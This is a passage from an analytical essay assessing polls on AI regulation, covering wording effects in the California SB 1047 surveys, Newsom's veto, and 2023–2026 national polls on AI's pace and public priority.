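The Chamber's question omits the bill's safety purpose. Respondents read that there would be an agency, fines and perhaps lost jobs. Just before, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They were then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important. People who have just said this may be reluctant to support a law that would apparently drive the industry away.

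Rosenblatt then reported that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions in his memo asked about this. The concern appeared in the poll's wording, and he attributed it to the respondents. Even with that wording, only 46% opposed the bill, and 26% were neutral.

AIPI's question was much fairer. It gave opponents slightly more words than supporters (55 to 47) and put the opponents' case last. It included the Chamber's warning about companies leaving and its concern for small developers, but attributed both to opponents. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that AIPI "at least attempts to present balanced arguments". The question was still tilted in its opening description, and perhaps in having opponents accuse the other side of "fear mongering", which makes them sound quarrelsome.

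The July respondents also rated the bill's main provisions separately. The proposed regulator had the lowest support, at 53% to 13%, compared with 73% to 6% for emergency shutdown and 74% to 5% for safety measures in general. The Chamber thus opened with the least popular part of the bill, while AIPI opened with safety testing, one of the more popular parts, at 67% to 11%. AIPI's release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, mistakenly gives the 73% result for emergency shutdown as the result for testing.

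The same release emphasises that tech workers supported the bill by 64% to 17%, but does not say how many were surveyed. AIPI's breakdown by occupation implies that they made up roughly a tenth of the weighted sample, or about 100 people, because support for the regulator was 71% among tech workers, 51% among everyone else and 53% overall. Their margin of error would be around ten points even before weighting, which reduces precision. Tech workers probably favoured the bill, but the poll cannot show that they favoured it more than other Californians, 58% of whom did.

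### The sponsors' polls

The bill's sponsors got their high figures with a description that was accurate but one-sided. Both polls described the bill as requiring companies that build the most powerful AI to test it before release. If the tests showed that it could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Neither poll mentioned a cost, a new board or any reason to object. In May, David Binder Research gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions, and support rose from 77% to 82%.

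The sponsors' 80% figure from September came from a question with no "not sure" option. Economic Security Project Action first asked whether people supported the bill, and 78% did, 12% did not and 10% were unsure. It then asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80% chose sign and 20% chose reject. Forcing a choice thus added two points to the bill's side and eight to the other. Economic Security Project Action put the 80% in the headline of *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) and did not mention the missing option. When AIPI asked the same thing in July and allowed "not sure", 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% did not know. The YouGov respondents lived all over the United States, so most of them had no vote in California.

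### A question written by both sides

In September AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI says the two developed the questions and wording together after criticism of earlier polls, but it doesn't say what the criticisms were or which words Ball changed.

Respondents now read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certification of compliance, create "a new state board to regulate these AI models" and let the attorney general bring civil actions. This description included the state powers that AIPI had left out in July, but it didn't mention bureaucrats, as the Chamber's wording had. The opponents' case came first and had become more specific. They argued that the bill could centralise power within the industry by harming open-source AI, which they called essential for competition,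 innovation and even safety research. The supporters' case was almost the same as before.

Voters supported the bill by 62% to 25%, close to the July result of 59% to 20%. This is the best evidence that AIPI's earlier wording had not created the majority. The two polls used different objections, and a majority supported the bill even in July, when the question included the economic case against it. The September result alone might only show that Ball had picked an argument with little popular appeal, since jobs and red tape probably worry more voters than the fate of open-source software does.

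Support fell in the later questions, where respondents learned more about the opposition. When they weighed arguments from both sides, including the view that laws should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they were told which public figures stood on each side, support dropped below a majority, with 48% siding with supporters and 33% with critics. Supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15.

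Some of that decline may come from the change in question, because agreeing with a side's arguments is not the same as supporting its bill. In July, support had also varied between questions without any new arguments, with 59% in favour of the bill but only 47% wanting their representatives to vote for it. Besides names, the question about public figures included the claim that the bill was vague and could burden startups, and the supporters' reply that it would protect the public while keeping California at the forefront.

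The names seem to have influenced the answers, especially among Democrats. They went from 68% for the bill in the opening question to 50% siding with its supporters in this one, while Republicans went from 53% to 47%, so the gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to three. The critics named included two Democrats, former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, and the supporters included Elon Musk. Few people had studied the bill, and knowing who opposed it could evidently sway them much as an argument would.

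AIPI and Ball also asked who should regulate AI. If Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought only the federal government should handle AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The Chamber had found that 51% thought AI policies were "best addressed" at the federal level and 25% preferred the state. But the Chamber did not ask what people wanted if Congress failed to act, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Someone can think a national law would be best and still want a state law until one passes.

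The Chamber and AIPI used different samples, dates, answer options and preceding questions, and only a split-sample experiment could measure how much the wording contributed. But the bill trailed by 18 points in the Chamber's poll and led by 37 in the one AIPI wrote with Ball, a gap so wide that wording must account for most of it. Slanted wording could reverse the result, but a fair statement of the opposing case did not. The Chamber's question is a reasonable guide to how voters might react to an unanswered opposition advertisement, and the sponsors' questions to how they might react to an advertisement for the bill. Voters in a real campaign would see both, so the September poll is the most useful of the set, though its later questions suggest that the majority's support was weak.

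### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

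Newsom's main complaint was that the bill looked only at the largest models, almost the opposite of the Chamber's warning to voters that the law would fine small startups. No poll had asked voters about his objection. The closest was AIPI's July question, in which 14% called the bill too aggressive, 60% just right and 25% not aggressive enough. Respondents could not have judged the bill by his standard, because AIPI had not told them which models it covered.

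Newsom did not mention public opinion in his message. Economic Security California Action, the co-sponsor, blamed the tech industry's power and cited the 80% again in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). But AIPI's July poll suggests that vetoing a popular bill carried limited political risk. In that poll, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who supported SB 1047, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference.

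After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on the largest models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill. Newsom signed that bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in late September 2025.

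## Independent polls and the claim of a public mandate

Pollsters who do not campaign on AI mostly agree with AIPI that far more Americans want AI developed cautiously than quickly. But voters have ranked AI low among the issues they care about, which weakens AIPI's claim that the majorities in its polls amount to a public mandate.

### How far wording moves the answer

The SB 1047 polls could not isolate the effect of wording. YouGov did isolate it in an April 2023 split-sample test of 1,000 adult citizens, which asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just requested the pause in an open letter.

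| What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57% | 22% |
| The signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" | 61% | 19% |
| The same fears, then critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for these versions. But each group had only about 333 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is over seven points even before weighting. Mentioning the signatories' fears may have raised support by as much as 11 points or not at all. All three groups had also just answered questions about what might wipe out humanity, so the lead-in was not neutral. No group read the critics' case alone, whereas respondents to the California Chamber of Commerce's poll did.

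An earlier YouGov poll that month used the signatories' version with 20,810 adults and found that 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. Support was eight points higher than in the later poll for the same wording, a gap twice as large as the largest difference between the three versions. The earlier poll was conducted closer to the letter's release, and its respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. Either could have raised support.

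Two polls on a federal regulator differed even more. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked people whether they favoured having a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices; 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a very similar question to 2,444 adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. It estimated 70% in favour and 21% against. The 15-point gap in support is much larger than the four points or so that chance would explain.

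The open letter appeared between the two polls, and the publicity may have won some people over to regulation. The samples also differed. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", but that ought to have made a regulator more attractive, not less. Polls with nearly identical wording can produce different results, so a ten-point gap between AIPI and another pollster is not good evidence that either slanted its question.

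The answers a poll offers can affect its result more than the arguments it presents. In Public First's 2023 poll, the most popular choice was to keep the present pace. But only 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts, so without the option of keeping the present pace, the same respondents would favour slowing by three to one. AI Impacts also lists a YouGov poll in which 80% supported the six-month pause and 19% opposed it. Almost nobody was undecided, probably because respondents could not choose "not sure". In YouGov's April test, about a fifth took neither side.

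### The 2026 polls

Three polls from 2026 asked whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll, and YouGov (2026) reports its May polls for The Economist. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

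| Poll | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults, random panel | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov for The Economist, 9–11 May | Adult citizens, opt-in panel | 71% | 27% at most | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, random panel | 64% | 27% | 8% |

So a majority chose "too fast" even when they could say that the pace was fine, and two of the three samples were random ones. (Weighting cost AP-NORC about as much precision as it cost AIPI in June. Its margin of ±2.9 points is what a simple random sample of about 1,140 people would give.)

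The three polls also support the low share of respondents, 8%, who favored speeding up AI development in AIPI's launch poll. In each of the three, no more than 8% said AI development was too slow.

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting anybody to slow it down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked directly what US AI companies should do. Of the four answers offered, 30% of adults chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", 47% chose to slow down, and at most 23% chose another answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This fits AIPI's June finding that most voters prefer safety standards to a ban.

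Quinnipiac found a larger majority for AI rules than AIPI did. It asked whether people supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% did while 9% did not. In June, AIPI had found 78% to 8% for standards over no regulation. Quinnipiac has no stake in the matter, and live interviewers dialled random telephone numbers for its May survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), so a majority of this size does not depend on using an opt-in panel. AIPI's result may partly reflect its mention of bioweapons, but other pollsters can evidently find such a majority without mentioning them.

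Quinnipiac's question also had a weakness. It presented slower development as the drawback of safety standards, but 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so most of them probably saw slower development as another reason to say yes. A question that mentioned lost jobs or an advantage for China would have been a harder test of support.

Fox News came closer to that test by asking voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China", and eight in ten chose careful development. AIPI had found that 75% of respondents in both parties preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be first, so an outside poll supports both the direction and the size of its result on this point.

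Quinnipiac's figures on fear and trust are also close to those from AIPI's 2023 launch. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, compared with 76% in AIPI's, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. As in AIPI's poll, the total for concern includes many people who were only "somewhat" concerned (35% of Quinnipiac's sample).

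There is less support for AIPI's view of which dangers matter most. Quinnipiac, whose question did not rank the dangers in advance, found 52% of respondents more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. AIPI's question called the known threats "weaker", and respondents favored concentrating on unknown future ones by 53% to 19%. The two questions divide the dangers differently, though, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus is both a human misusing AI and the kind of catastrophe AIPI worries about.

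None of these results bears on AIPI's figures for company liability, chip exports or a guaranteed off switch. The evidence on those topics still comes mostly from AIPI's own questions.

The AI Policy Institute's June report has a section headed "Partisan differences are negligible", a claim that also needs qualifying. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC later found a gap of 22 points, at 76% to 54%. The two pollsters use different samples, so the gap may not have grown as much as this suggests. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that by October President Trump had pushed back against slowing AI development, and some Republicans may have followed him, as they seem to have done on his White House accord. The parties still agreed on keeping AI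 under human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that this was an extremely or very important task for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

### What a mandate would need

In releases on its California polls, AIPI claimed a "decisive public mandate" and an "undeniable public mandate". A mandate in the usual sense comes from an election, in which voters choose a candidate who has told them what he or she will do, so a poll can't confer one. The claim has to rest instead on the argument that representatives should generally do what their voters want, especially when most voters in both parties have wanted it for years. On this argument, representatives should pass safety rules for AI because most voters in both parties have wanted them since at least 2023.

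The requirement that the majority last is sensible, since few people think legislators should obey every passing mood. Opponents can accept the principle and still dispute whether public support for AI rules meets its requirements. They can also accept the whole argument and point out that voters' support for some rules does not mean they support any particular bill.

### Last of thirteen issues

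AIPI conceded at its launch that AI mattered little to voters compared with other issues. In Gallup's 2023 surveys, under 1% named AI as the country's most important problem, according to AI Impacts. In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's effects. When it asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

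Voters still seem to give AI low priority after three years of rapid progress in the technology. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues they said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its main targets. He had no obvious motive to make AI look unimportant. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast, so many were concerned about it but cared more about other issues.

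Voters sound far more worried when a pollster asks about AI on its own. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% considered it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37% very urgent. The poll had a good sample of 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file (Fox News, 2026). But respondents who rate one issue at a time can call all of them urgent, while those who rank issues must put something at the bottom. The ranking is the better guide to how people will vote, though the rating may better show how they would react if a lawmaker raised the subject.

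Voters can hold sound and sincere views on AI even if they rank it low among their concerns, just as few people want Congress to neglect aviation safety even though hardly anyone would name it as a top concern. A legislator who is already voting on an AI bill has no reason to discount the majority just because its members think more about other things. The low ranking does count against the stronger claim that voters have told Congress to make time for AI at the expense of other business. It also makes ignoring them fairly safe politically, which Governor Newsom could have inferred from AIPI's own poll before he vetoed SB 1047.

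This may be changing, at least locally. Fortune reported in October that data centres were featuring prominently in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. But people who vote to stop a data centre may have no view on how the government should test AI models.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Polls on AI policy may also create some of the opinions they report. Rethink Priorities, discussing its own results, warned that the subject was complicated and new to most respondents. It said pollsters needed to make sure they were measuring meaningful attitudes, not "pseudo-opinions", meaning answers that people come up with because somebody asked.

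Monmouth found that only 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities estimated 48%. Monmouth's mention of computers that think for themselves may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities let people express finer degrees of good and harm, so fewer of them chose the middle answer. If people had settled views on AI, a description and a longer scale would not have changed the results that much.

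Views on a pause were more consistent across polls. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, included the opposing view of other technology leaders and offered a neutral answer. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Support was six to ten points below YouGov's figures but still about twice the opposition. People seem to have genuinely leaned towards caution but had only a vague idea of how good or bad AI would be overall.

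Another remedy is to inform people before asking them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland uses a questionnaire that presents the positive results of AI and then the concerns about it, including the fear that bad actors could use it to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons systems. The Program describes some of the concerns as "long term or hypothetical". AIPI, by contrast, asked voters in June to agree that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI. A briefing leads to better-informed answers, but its author has to decide how likely to make a catastrophe sound, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Publishing the briefing in full, as one would a poll question, at least lets readers judge it.

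Stable totals also do not establish whether people hold firm opinions about AI. If most people lean towards caution when asked, polls will find the same majority every year, even if few people have thought about AI in between and many change their answers. Pollsters could check by asking the same people the same question some months apart and counting how many give the same answer both times.

### From a principle to a bill

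People can firmly want AI regulation without having decided most of what a bill should contain. In *Preliminary survey results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) found a broad consensus in the United States and Europe that AI needs careful management. They wrote that developers, policymakers and researchers still had to work out what kind of management or regulation would satisfy the public, and they did not present the consensus as support for any one law.

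Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured care, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In another Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, although six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Most of AIPI's June questions were about whether the federal government should oversee AI, and many of the voters who said yes may still doubt that Washington would write good rules.

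Voters are divided by party on international rules. Six in ten Democrats told Fox News in May that they favoured coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently. Neither party won a majority when AP-NORC asked which would do a better job of handling AI; 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

Voters also want things that can conflict with strict rules. According to Fortune's report on the AP-NORC poll, most adults said it was highly important for US AI policy to help the economy grow, and about half wanted it to promote innovation. These answers don't show whether people would give up human control, growth or innovation if a bill forced a choice. The polls on SB 1047 came closer to testing such choices. Support weakened as respondents learned more about the opposition, though supporters still outnumbered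 opponents in the poll that AIPI wrote with a critic.

### AIPI's best reply

AIPI can answer these criticisms by arguing that the direction of public opinion hardly ever changes. It says its own results hold "across party, 2024 vote, and age", and other pollsters have found similar results in other years. In 2023, Ipsos asked whether "unchecked development of AI" or government regulation slowing it down was the bigger risk, and 75% chose unchecked development while 21% chose regulation. Three years later, even among Republicans, 54% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. If these answers were noise, some reputable poll should by now have found a public that wants AI developed faster.

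The best evidence on how opinion has changed over time comes from Pew, which has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August, around the time that ChatGPT made AI familiar. That share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and in June 2026 it was 52%, against 9% who were more excited. Concern has stayed at that level for nearly three years, which is too long for a passing mood, though Pew's question measures feelings about AI rather than support for laws.

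Young adults' views have been less steady. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This group also uses AI a great deal, so greater familiarity has not made them view it more favourably. The recent rise favours AIPI's side, but a share that rose 20 points in two years could presumably fall again.

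The reply works best against attempts to prevent regulation altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the provision, along with officials from both parties. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article in the Cobb County Courier by researchers who had run their own poll, said the senators were in line with most Americans, "whatever motivated lawmakers". Many of the governors may have been defending their states' powers. But a senator who wanted to know the public's view could have relied on the majority for regulation in general, because a bar on state rules disappoints nearly everyone who wants regulation of any kind. The senator could not have used that majority to decide whether a bill should require licences, audits or only published safety plans.
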